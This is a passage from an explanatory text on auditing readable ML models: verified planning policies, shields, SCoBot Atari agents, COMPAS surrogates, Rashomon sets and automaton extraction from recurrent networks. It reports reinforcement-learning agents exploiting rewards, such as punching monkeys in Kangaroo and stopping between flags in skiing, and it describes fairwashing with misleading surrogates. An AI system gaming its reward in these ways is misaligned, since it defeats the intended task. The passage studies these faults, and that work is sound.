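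The robot task also suggests how to prove a policy safe without knowing the environment exactly. The robot's distance sensors don't behave linearly, so the researchers gave the solver a looser model that allows a range of readings after each move. A policy that is safe for every reading in the range is also safe in the real environment, as long as the real readings always fall within that range. However, the solver may report crashes that could never happen.

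Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, tried a model closer to a rule set. A formula network turns the situation into yes-or-no conditions such as $y \leq 5$. Each unit in the next layer is a rule that joins some of these conditions with "and" or "or". The last layer adds up a score for each action from the rules that hold, and the policy takes the possible action with the highest score. When the researchers built the conditions from those in the task description, the rules had only six to eight conditions on average. But the rule layer has between 128 and 512 units, and each rule only adds to a total, as in Boomer.

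The verifier had 24 hours for each of 26 tasks. It finished for only 5 of the neural teachers, compared with 12 formula networks trained to copy the teacher's chosen action and 16 trained to copy its scores for all the actions. In one case, the time fell from more than six hours to 43 seconds. The formula networks were easier to check, but most of the policies the verifier finished checking were unsafe. It proved that four teachers, four networks trained on scores and one network trained on actions were safe.

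### Repairs without a person

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, automated the kind of repair that Bastani and colleagues made by hand. Their program plays many games and, in each one that ends badly, finds the decision that made safety impossible. It then makes the smallest change to the numbers in the trees' leaves that alters every bad decision found so far, and starts again. When it finds no more faults, it runs a verifier.

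The verifier proved six of the repaired policies safe. For most of the others, it ran out of time or memory, but tests found far fewer unsafe starts than before.

Fixing only the exact cases in an audit report can achieve almost nothing. In one version of the aircraft-parts task, the original policy could fail from every possible start. The program found 2,574 faults, and after it adjusted the leaves, a verifier proved the policy safe. Cascioli and colleagues also patched each of the same 2,574 decisions separately, but this left the policy unsafe from every start. The question that Bastani and colleagues added to their Pong tree worked because it changed the move throughout a region.

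Making a policy safer can also make it less useful. In a block-stacking task, repairs to the policy removed the last unsafe starts found in testing, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 37% because the policy began going in circles. Going in circles forever doesn't violate "never enter an unsafe state", so a proof of that property wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Making the safety rules readable instead

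Another approach leaves the player as an unreadable network and adds a readable check on its actions. A shield is a program that blocks any action whose risk of breaking a safety rule is too high. It is normally a huge table of the permitted actions in every situation. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns the table into small decision trees. One tree sorts situations into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. For each group of critical or dangerous situations, another tree gives the permitted actions. If a user asks why the shield blocked an action, the program shows how that action could lead to an accident even if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards.

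For a car on a three-lane highway, the table has 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes. The tree that sorts situations has 57, and the trees for permitted actions have about 45 on average, so a person who wants to understand one decision has to read about 100 nodes at most. An auditor who wants to check the whole shield gains less, because there may be a dozen or more trees for permitted actions, and together they could easily be larger than the single tree they replace.

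The trees are short partly because people supplied useful conditions, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle in the lane. Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable the trees are by counting their nodes, and leave a user study for later. The trees match the table exactly, but the table comes from a model of the road. If other cars never brake suddenly in that model, the shield will permit actions that are unsafe when real cars do, and the trees will classify those actions as safe.

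## A Pong-playing agent that followed its opponent's paddle

In the Atari version of Pong, the computer controls the opposing paddle, and an agent can win by watching that paddle instead of the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found this fault by reading part of a decision tree and confirmed it by changing the game.

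### How the agent chooses a move

Delfosse and colleagues call their agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage that passes on only quantities that people have named, so later stages have nothing else to work with. SCoBots choose a move in three stages:

1. A detector lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, position, previous position, size and colour.
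2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds and picks a move.

In symbols,

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the latest few screens, $\Omega_t$ the list of objects, $\Gamma_t$ the list of relations and $a_t$ the move. The detector is $\omega$, the formulas are $\mu$ and the tree is $\rho$.

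To make the tree, the researchers trained a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, to do the third stage. They then used VIPER to fit a tree to the network's choices. The tree itself plays the game, so it is the deployed system and not a surrogate.

Trees need the second stage more than networks do. A network can subtract one position from another to work out whether the ball is above its paddle, but an ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it would need many comparisons to approximate the same thing. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees got worse in six of nine Atari games, while the networks got clearly worse in only one. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that Atari-playing trees that tested single positions never came close to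 matching the networks they imitated. Trees that could also test the difference between two positions matched or beat the networks in most of the games, including Pong, where as few as 16 nodes were enough.

In Pong, where the best possible score is 21, SCoBots averaged 17.2. Ordinary deep agents, neural networks that take the raw screen as input, averaged 16.4. Nothing seemed wrong with either kind of agent from these scores alone.

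### A path that left out the ball

The researchers traced the tree's path for one situation in a game of Pong. The choice of move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the ball seemed to have almost no effect on it.

This was odd, since the player has to hit the ball, so Delfosse and colleagues looked more closely at the opponent and noticed that the game makes it follow the ball's height with a short delay. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. An agent that keeps level with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball, and in ordinary games it has almost no reason to prefer one over the other. They add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide. It is less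 clear why flicker would matter to the SCoBots in these experiments, which got their positions from the game's memory.

A single path is weak evidence about a whole tree, because some of the path's conditions may be unnecessary and other paths may use the ball. So the researchers removed the opponent from the agents' inputs while it kept playing as before. The scores of both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play.

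Earlier importance maps of the deep agents had looked reassuring. These maps mark the parts of the screen that most influence a network's choice, and they highlighted the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues say their results call into question how faithful such maps are, but the maps did include the opponent's paddle. A viewer could see that it mattered and assume that the agent was watching its opponent in order to aim past it. The tree's path was more useful because it showed how the agent used the opponent's position.

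Hiding the opponent is a crude test for a deep agent, which has never seen a game of Pong with one paddle and might fail just because the picture is unfamiliar. A second altered game avoids this problem. The opponent stays visible, but after hitting the ball it stands still until the player returns it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried this game on six kinds of deep agent. They measure the change in performance as

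$$PC = \frac{(S_{mod} - R_{mod}) - (S_{org} - R_{org})}{|S_{org} - R_{org}|},$$

where $S$ is the agent's score, $R$ is the score of random play, and the labels stand for the modified and original games. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, dropped from 18 to −15. Random play scores about −20.6 in both games, so the agent's lead over random play shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. Four of the other five kinds of agent also lost most of their lead. The exception, IMPALA, went only from 9 to 6, so an agent can learn Pong without relying heavily on the opponent's movements.

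Reading the tree raised the suspicion that the agent was following its opponent's paddle, and the altered games confirmed it. Someone could have found the fault without reading the tree, but only by thinking to hide or stop the opponent, and they would have had no reason to try that with an agent that won nearly every point. The reader also had to know Pong well enough to find the path strange, since a novice might have thought that lining up with the opponent was good tactics.

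The pneumonia researchers similarly suspected that their neural network had learned the asthma pattern, but they reported no test of it. Delfosse and colleagues tested their own suspicion, which gave them evidence about deep agents whose reasoning nobody could read.

### Removing the opponent from the inputs

The researchers fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects before training. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was hidden. It won by returning steep shots that were hard for the opponent to catch.

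This agent never receives the opponent's position, so no test is needed to show that it ignores it. Caruana warned against removing asthma from the pneumonia data in the same way, because related variables could stand in for it. In Pong, the ball's height could stand in for the opponent's, since the two are nearly identical. But the agent was supposed to follow the ball, so the substitution does no harm here.

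The 2018 Pong trees could not have had this fault, because their inputs did not include an opponent. An auditor would have correctly found no opponent-watching in those trees, but only because of the choice of inputs. Since the inputs rule out some faults before training starts, an auditor should read the list of inputs before the rules.

### The kangaroo that punched monkeys

In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. Punching monkeys also earns points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys without finishing the level. SCoBots that did this averaged 2,777 points, close to the human benchmark of 3,035, so the problem was again hard to detect from the score.

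The Pong agent was rewarded for the right thing but used the wrong cue, its opponent's paddle, to earn points. In *Kangaroo*, the scoring itself encourages punching. A reader of the tree could see that the agent was going after monkeys, but needed the game's documentation to know that this was not the goal of the game.

The researchers added a reward for progress toward the joey, because removing the monkeys from the inputs would not have led the agent to climb. The agent earned this reward by moving left on some floors, right on the others, and upward. In the test, the new agents completed the level every time and averaged 4,050 points, so punching monkeys was not the best way to score with this amount of training.

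Adding a reward gives less assurance than leaving out an input, because the agent may find an unexpected way to collect the reward. This happened in a skiing game where the agent is supposed to pass between pairs of flags. The researchers first rewarded it for its position relative to the flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. The extra reward in *Kangaroo* is for moving in a set direction on each floor, so an agent could also collect it by memorizing the route, without learning to look for ladders. Moving the ladders would test this, but the tools available in 2024 changed games by editing the console's memory, which does not store the ladders' positions.

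### Testing agents on many altered games

Blüml and colleagues built a collection of such tests called HackAtari, with more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Most of the variations should make the game easier, or at least no harder, for a person. They also recruited 128 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15.

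| Game and change | PPO agent, original | PPO agent, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops | 18 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 18 | 36 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 997 | 674 |

The *Kangaroo* result fits the earlier diagnosis. Removing the monkeys removes the points for punching them, but the agent can still score by collecting fruit or reaching the joey. Although nothing left in the game could stop it, the agent scored zero, which means it collected no fruit and never reached the joey.

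The comparison with people is imperfect. They played the altered game last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents could not. The people were also beginners. They lost heavily in both versions of Pong, and the PPO agent's score after its collapse was about the same as theirs in the ordinary game. But the agents' failures are striking even without the comparison. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a road, some agents that regularly crossed through moving traffic never got across when the traffic stood still.

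SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance of any agents tested, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of 15 games. Most changes to how a game works still caused large drops, so being able to read an agent's tree had not removed its other shortcuts. Colour changes hardly affected SCoBots or other agents that work with lists of objects, partly because the lists came from the game's memory, where the ball has the same position whatever its colour. A detector that had to find the ball on the screen might do worse.

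Some of the advantage may come from the restricted inputs rather than the tree. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) kept the neural network but blanked out everything on the screen except the relevant objects, which made the agents more robust to altered games. In the HackAtari tests, an agent trained on such masked images scored 12 against the stopped opponent, while the PPO agent that saw the whole screen scored −15, and neither agent was readable.

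A newer collection allows more kinds of change. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 45 Atari games from scratch, so a researcher can move the ladders in *Kangaroo* or turn a bonus into a penalty. The team trained PPO agents on 15 of the original games and tested them on altered versions. Most changes lowered the agents' scores, including some that made the game easier, and the *Kangaroo* shortcut also appeared in the rebuilt game. Running all the altered games took about two hours on a single graphics processor, so these tests take little computing time once someone has thought of a useful change.

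*JAXtari* warns that some changes to a game alter its goal, difficulty or best strategy. A lower score after such a change is poor evidence of a shortcut. The new maze in *Ms. Pac-Man* may be one example, because people did worse in it too. Stopping the opponent in Pong is a better test because the best way to return the ball stays the same.

### What the word "ball" refers to

Reading the tree audits only $\rho$, the last stage. A rule that appears to use the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball does so only if the earlier stages supply that distance. A person can check the short formulas in $\mu$, but the detector $\omega$ is harder to check because in a realistic system it is likely to be another neural network.

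The published experiments avoid this problem. Delfosse and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues both took the objects from the game's memory with OCAtari, which is nearly perfect. The SCoBots paper also reports a test with worse detection, where the detector missed 5% of objects and the positions had random errors of about three pixels. Agents trained this way did about as well as before in every game except *Kangaroo*. But these agents used networks for the third stage, so the test is weak evidence about trees. Random errors are also fairly harmless because they aren't correlated with anything else in the game.

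If the detector's errors depend on the opponent's position, the agent could again follow its opponent without the tree showing it. Suppose a detector trained on ordinary games often loses the flickering ball and has learned to estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The tree might contain the rule "if the ball is above the paddle, move up", which looks correct, but the agent would still be following its opponent whenever the detector relied on that estimate. Removing the opponent from the list of objects would not help, because the detector would still use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's position.

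Checking the detector against the true positions would reveal this only in games where the ball and the opponent's paddle are often at different heights. In ordinary Pong, the two heights are so similar that the detector would look accurate. If the opponent stopped moving, the ball height reported by the detector would stop changing too, even while the real ball kept moving.

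## A three-rule list and the COMPAS recidivism score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that US courts use to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sells it, keeps the exact calculation secret. The researchers who suspected a Pong agent of following its opponent could change the game and run the agent again, but outsiders could not test COMPAS this way. One group of academics responded by learning a list of three rules that predicts about as well as COMPAS. Journalists, and later their critics, tried to work out what COMPAS does from the scores alone.

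Both efforts used records from Broward County, Florida, where judges use COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and matched them with later arrests. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

### The three rules and their accuracy

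The list comes from CORELS, the learner that searches for the rule list with the lowest sum of training mistakes and a penalty per rule. Angelino and colleagues ran it on the records of 6,907 Broward defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years, which in these data means a new arrest:

```
if age 18-20 and male: arrest
else if age 21-23 and 2-3 earlier offences: arrest
else if more than 3 earlier offences: arrest
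otherwise: no arrest
```

They report that such lists are about as accurate as COMPAS and match random forests. In ProPublica's tables, COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65%, if a medium or high label counts as a prediction of arrest. (ProPublica's better-known figure of 61% is the share of people with those labels who reoffended.) Neither the lists nor COMPAS predict very well, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 55% of the time.

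The comparison still weakens the case for a secret formula. A judge could memorise the three rules, whereas COMPAS comes with a 137-item questionnaire. Northpointe objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items assess a person's needs and don't enter the risk score. Even so, the violence score uses up to 26 of the items, according to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020).

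### What the proof of optimality covers

CORELS cannot try every list. With 200 candidate rules, there are about 300 billion ways to pick five and put them in order. Instead, it builds lists from the top down and calculates, for each unfinished list, the lowest score that any way of finishing it could reach:

$$b = \ell_p + \lambda K.$$

Here $\ell_p$ is the share of training examples that the $K$ rules so far get wrong, and $\lambda$ is again the penalty per rule. Later rules can't undo those mistakes, because they apply only to examples that the earlier rules didn't match. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01, the best complete list so far scores 0.36, and an unfinished list has three rules that already misclassify 34% of the defendants. Its bound is 0.37, so the program can discard it and every other list that begins with those three rules. Once the program has examined or discarded every list, the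 best one it found is optimal. CORELS usually finds that list within seconds and takes up to about ten minutes to prove that it is optimal.

The proof means that no list built from the same candidate rules has a lower score on the same training records with the same penalty. It doesn't cover rules missing from the candidates, other kinds of model, or accuracy on new defendants, which Angelino and colleagues measured separately on records kept back from training. Another list could also score the same or only slightly worse. Rudin and colleagues quote a slightly different list from CORELS, with ages 19–20 in the top rule and 21–22 in the next, perhaps because of a different training sample or different age groups. An 18-year-old man with no record is high-risk on one list and low-risk on the other.

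Optimality does not make the rules sensible. A woman with three earlier offences is low-risk at 20, high-risk at 21 and low-risk again at 24. This pattern makes little criminological sense, and the length penalty may be partly responsible. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 and about 6,200 training records, an extra rule is worth its penalty only if it corrects more than 60 predictions. If the records include fewer than 60 young women with two or three earlier offences, they cannot get a rule of their own, however often they reoffend.

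A reader can find this fault in a minute, which is the advantage Rudin and colleagues claim for the list. They don't recommend using it, but say people can criticise it because they can see what it computes. Angelino and colleagues also warn against basing policy on such lists, which give false positives and false negatives equal weight and don't represent causes.

The outcome is a problem too. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) that if arrest rates in different groups don't match their crime rates, both the outcome and the count of earlier offences are biased. An optimal list would reproduce that bias.

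### ProPublica's model of the scores

ProPublica had the COMPAS scores but not the formula, so it fitted a surrogate, a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicted whether COMPAS had labelled each one medium or high risk instead of low. Its inputs were race, sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

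Being Black added 0.477 to the log-odds of a medium or high label. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, a felony charge and no later arrest, the regression gives an 18% chance of such a label. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, it gives 26%. ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from comparing these two chances. The relative increase is smaller for people whose chance was already high.

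COMPAS does not ask about race, as ProPublica acknowledged. ProPublica claimed that Black defendants got higher scores than the other factors could explain, and its main article said that its statistical test had "isolated the effect of race". A regression can isolate that effect only if it has the right inputs in the right form.

ProPublica also compared errors and found that, among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labelled medium or high risk. This finding comes directly from the scores and arrest records, so it requires no surrogate and holds even if the regression is invalid.

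### The argument about age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the regression modelled age incorrectly. It puts everyone aged 25 to 45 in one band, but COMPAS appears to give a 26-year-old a clearly higher score than a 44-year-old. In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, according to a 2018 draft of the paper. If Black defendants are also younger within each band, the regression will count part of the effect of age as an effect of race.

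To recover the real effect of age, Rudin and colleagues started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. The guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and three subscales, each combining several questionnaire items. Only the two ages can lower the score. A person with no criminal history who has just been arrested for the first time should therefore have about the lowest score possible at that age. On a graph of scores against age, such people should form the bottom edge, and the guide's formula implies that this edge is straight.

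The lowest scores at each age form a curve. Each year of age lowers the violence score by 0.205 points on its underlying scale up to about age 22, but by only 0.026 after about 48. The curve for each score is based on about 100 people. The researchers also assumed that at most ages somebody had the lowest possible value on every subscale, which they could check only in part. They had data for all four criminal-involvement items and eight of the nine violence items, but for none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

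Next, they subtracted the age curve from each person's score and trained four kinds of model to predict the rest, once with race among the inputs and once without. The typical errors for the general score were:

| Kind of model | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

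Rudin and colleagues conclude that race does not improve the predictions, and that COMPAS depends on it weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. But adding race lowers the error for all four kinds of model, and it does so for the violence score as well. Small changes in typical error can also hide a sizeable gap between groups. If one half of the defendants score $\Delta$ points higher than the other half, leaving out the variable that separates them adds $\Delta^2/4$ to the average squared error. For the linear model, this gives

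$$\Delta = 2\sqrt{0.573^2 - 0.562^2} \approx 0.22.$$

A year of age is worth about 0.056 points for people under 33, so a gap of 0.22 would have about the same effect as being four years younger. The estimate is rough because it assumes two equal groups and ignores chance, but it suggests the table is compatible with a racial gap large enough to matter to a defendant.

Their second objection to ProPublica is stronger. An accurate model of COMPAS that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race, because other models can reproduce the scores almost as well without using race.

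A rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under wrongly flags Black defendants more often than white ones, because a larger share of them are young. The 2020 paper calls this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. But the 2018 draft puts the rule's gap between the two groups at about 10 percentage points, while ProPublica's figures give 21 points for COMPAS, so age alone doesn't account for the whole gap. The draft adds that a simple model using age and earlier offences produces a gap as large as that of COMPAS.

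### The replies

Northpointe had already complained in 2016 that the regression was misspecified. ProPublica answered that it was looking for a link between race and high scores among otherwise similar people, and had found one. This reply came before Rudin and colleagues raised the issue of the age bands, and doesn't settle it.

In a reply that Rudin and colleagues quote in their rejoinder, Northpointe said that the guide's formula was a "clearly informal description" and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Northpointe thus seems to concede that age enters the score nonlinearly. This also means that the official description misled careful readers.

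Northpointe made another correction to the work of Rudin and colleagues. They had found that the scores hardly depended on criminal history, which would be strange for a crime-prediction tool. But they had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, the relationship became somewhat clearer. Their surprising result may therefore have come partly from using the wrong input in their own models.

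The 2018 draft wrongly says that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. This error was easier to correct because ProPublica's analysis was public, so anyone could check the claim against its table. The 2020 version describes ProPublica's age bands correctly.

### Matching the scores with different inputs

The questionnaire asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage. Suppose that COMPAS raises the score for people who find it hard, and that Black defendants in Broward County report this more often than other defendants. A surrogate with a column for race but none for job prospects would give race a positive weight and match the scores fairly well. But it would predict too high a score for a Black defendant with good job prospects. An auditor who relied on it to remove the disparity would also look for a race input to delete, though COMPAS has none.

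Measuring fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate and the original agree, can't expose this mistake as long as race and job prospects are correlated in the tested cases. Someone with access to COMPAS could test for it directly by submitting two questionnaires that differ only in the answer about jobs.

### Why so many models are almost equally accurate

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, start from the observation that on a vast number of datasets, many standard learning methods perform about equally well. They study the *Rashomon set*, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

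$$\{\, f \in F : \text{error}(f) \leq \text{error}(f^*) + \epsilon \,\},$$

where $F$ is the collection of possible models and $f^*$ is the best one. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of $F$ that belongs to this set. A large ratio suggests that a simple model may be among the good ones.

The Broward data show how such a set gets large. Rearrest depends on many things that no record contains, so every model stops improving at about the same modest accuracy. Several columns contain overlapping information, so a model can use one instead of another with little change in its errors. With a test set of about 690 people, chance alone moves a measured accuracy of 65% up or down by nearly two percentage points, so an evaluator can't reliably distinguish models that differ by one point.

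*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) makes the link to noise explicit, arguing that people who work with noisy data have reason to choose simpler types of model, and that a larger share of those models are good. The researchers measured this share for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex. Allowing deeper trees never reduces the number of good models, because deeper trees can do everything that shallow ones can.

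Some of the evidence on race is indirect. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) call ProPublica's conclusion unwarranted. They found good logistic models and decision trees for the Broward data that do not rely on race, and race tended to matter only in models that made little use of criminal history. Because these models predict reoffending rather than COMPAS scores, they show that a court could do without race, but not whether COMPAS uses it.

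Fisher and colleagues address the scores themselves. Using 3,373 defendants, they consider all the models of a given type that predict the COMPAS violence score well, and look for the ones that rely most and least on race and sex. They measure reliance as

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{error of } f \text{ after swapping race and sex between people}}{\text{ordinary error of } f}.$$

A value of 1 means the swap makes no difference. The result is a range instead of a single number, which better reflects what outsiders can know. But the range includes the true value for COMPAS only if one of the good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

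An auditor who receives a single model should therefore ask whether it is the deployed system or a surrogate. If it is the deployed system, the auditor can ask why the supplier chose it over equally accurate models. A lender or court that objects to one rule may be able to have an equally accurate model without it. If it is a surrogate, its rules are one of many possible accounts of the system. In either case, models that are equally accurate on the records can behave differently on other cases, as the loan tree and loan list showed.

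The choice of surrogate matters most when the audited company makes it. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) show in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a company can explain an unfair model with a surrogate that looks fairer. As a safeguard, they propose calculating how widely unfairness varies among all high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, an auditor should give little weight to the one the company supplied.

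### Access to the model itself

Rudin and colleagues want courts to stop using secret models for such decisions, since simple public ones predict equally well. CORELS can support that demand when a supplier says that no short rule list would be accurate enough. Its certified list shows how well the best short list built from the candidate rules does on the training records, and testing then shows whether that list predicts as well for new people.

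Northpointe replied that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. The people whom the agencies score do not have that access. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS as advice in 2016, but reports containing a score there must warn that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs the factors. By 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was trying to publish its model under a patent.

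Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose case the 2018 draft describes, found an error on his COMPAS form after he was refused parole. He could not get the decision changed because, without the formula, he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues also list people with long, violent records and very low violence scores, including one with 22 arrests and the lowest possible score. They suspect data errors, but only someone with both the formula and the recorded answers could check.

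A readable formula doesn't prevent such errors, though it lets people recalculate a score if they think to check it. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, public scoring system, and the man killed a bystander after his release. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* lists ten requirements that courts should address before using such tools further, and describes them as largely unfulfilled.

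An auditor with access can also test whether the supplied rules are the real ones. A COMPAS score is the output of a computer program, so the true formula, applied to the recorded answers, should reproduce every past score exactly. A surrogate that is right 99% of the time would fail this test. Rules that pass could still differ from the deployed program on combinations of answers missing from the records, so the auditor should also run the program on invented cases that include such combinations.

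## Rules extracted from recurrent networks and transformers

An auditor who can run a system on invented inputs can write down rules that might describe the system, search for an input on which they fail, correct the rules and search again. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) automated this loop for recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a long list of numbers, after each symbol.

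Their rules take the form of a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of states of its own, and a rule for each combination of state and symbol gives the next state. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. This one checks whether the parentheses in a string match, provided that no pair contains another pair:

```
none open (accept):  "(" -> one open   ")" -> broken     letter -> none open
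one open:            "(" -> broken     ")" -> none open  letter -> one open
broken:              anything -> broken
```

The automaton correctly accepts "a(b)c" and rejects "(a", but it wrongly rejects "(())". Correcting that requires another state for "two open", and no finite number of states is enough for every depth of nesting.

### Searching for a disagreement

The procedure builds on L*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton from a teacher who can answer two kinds of question. One is whether a particular string is acceptable, which the network can answer by processing the string. The other is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails. Answering that exactly for a network is probably impractical, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer:

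1. L* runs the network on many short strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the results.
2. A second program builds a rough automaton by sorting the network's states into groups and treating each group as a single state. At first, everything is in one group.
3. The program compares the two automata until it finds a string on which they disagree, then runs the network on that string.
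4. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, the string is a counterexample and L* proposes a new automaton. If the network contradicts the rough automaton, the program splits one of the groups.

The loop ends when the two automata match or time runs out.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has processed it. Every state in the L* automaton is also necessary to fit the network's answers, so a large automaton means that the network's behaviour is complicated. A match between the two automata is weaker evidence, since both may misdescribe the network in the same way. In one experiment, the loop stopped at a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language, and the automaton described the network poorly. The method did well on simple languages, recovering exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated ones.

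### Networks with perfect scores

Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognise balanced parentheses. It correctly classified all of its about 44,700 training strings, which had nesting up to 11 levels deep. During the extraction, each automaton handled nesting to a certain depth, and each counterexample added another level. Then the search found a deeply nested, unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the nesting was no deeper than in the training set.

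When the researchers replaced the search with random sampling, they found only two counterexamples in 400 seconds, and neither exposed a mistake by the network. The resulting automaton could track nested parentheses only two levels deep.

Other networks failed on much shorter strings. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on both its 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The search found within seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random sampling found nothing in 400 seconds.

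Another network was trained to accept strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. It also had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L* produced an automaton for exactly this language, and anyone who read it then would have concluded that the network had learned its task. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which it should have rejected because the digits 2 to 5 are missing.

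The extracted automaton was most useful when it appeared to match the network but did not. It described precisely what the network should do, so a disagreement showed where the network did something else. But a disagreement proves only that the automaton misdescribes the network, so someone still has to know the right answer. Of the seven counterexamples that the search generated for the email network, the network was wrong on three and the automaton was wrong on four.

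The rules also become unreadable when a network has many faults. The last automaton for the digit-counting network had 118 states. The one for the email network had 134, but it matched the network's answers on the training set barely better than chance. An auditor would know that the email network was faulty and have several examples of its faults, but no usable account of what the network had learned.

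### What a fidelity figure can promise

The 118-state automaton agreed with its network on all the training strings and on more than 99.9% of random strings. To see how much reassurance such a figure gives, suppose a surrogate and the original model agree on all of $n$ randomly drawn inputs. If they really disagree on a share $p$ of such inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. The test rules out, at 95% confidence, any $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%. What remains is

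$$p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a disagreement, the true disagreement rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 disagreements in a million inputs. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a disagreement. All of them would have to use new inputs, since the surrogate will agree with the original on strings used to correct it.

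The limit also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. In the parentheses task, only 2 of the 28 symbols are parentheses, so the chance that a random string of ten symbols consists entirely of parentheses is about 1 in 290 billion ($14^{10}$). An evaluator who tested 10,000 random strings a day for a lifetime would probably never see one, but a person who types nested formulas might produce them often.

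If no input is more than $k$ times as likely in use as it was in testing, the disagreement rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate in testing. With $k = 100$ and 10,000 tests without a disagreement, the limit rises from 0.03% to 3%. If users can enter something the tests could never have included, like the low earners with few debts in the loan example, there is no limit. An attacker who chooses the inputs needs to find only one that causes a disagreement.

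### Agents with similar rules and different behaviour

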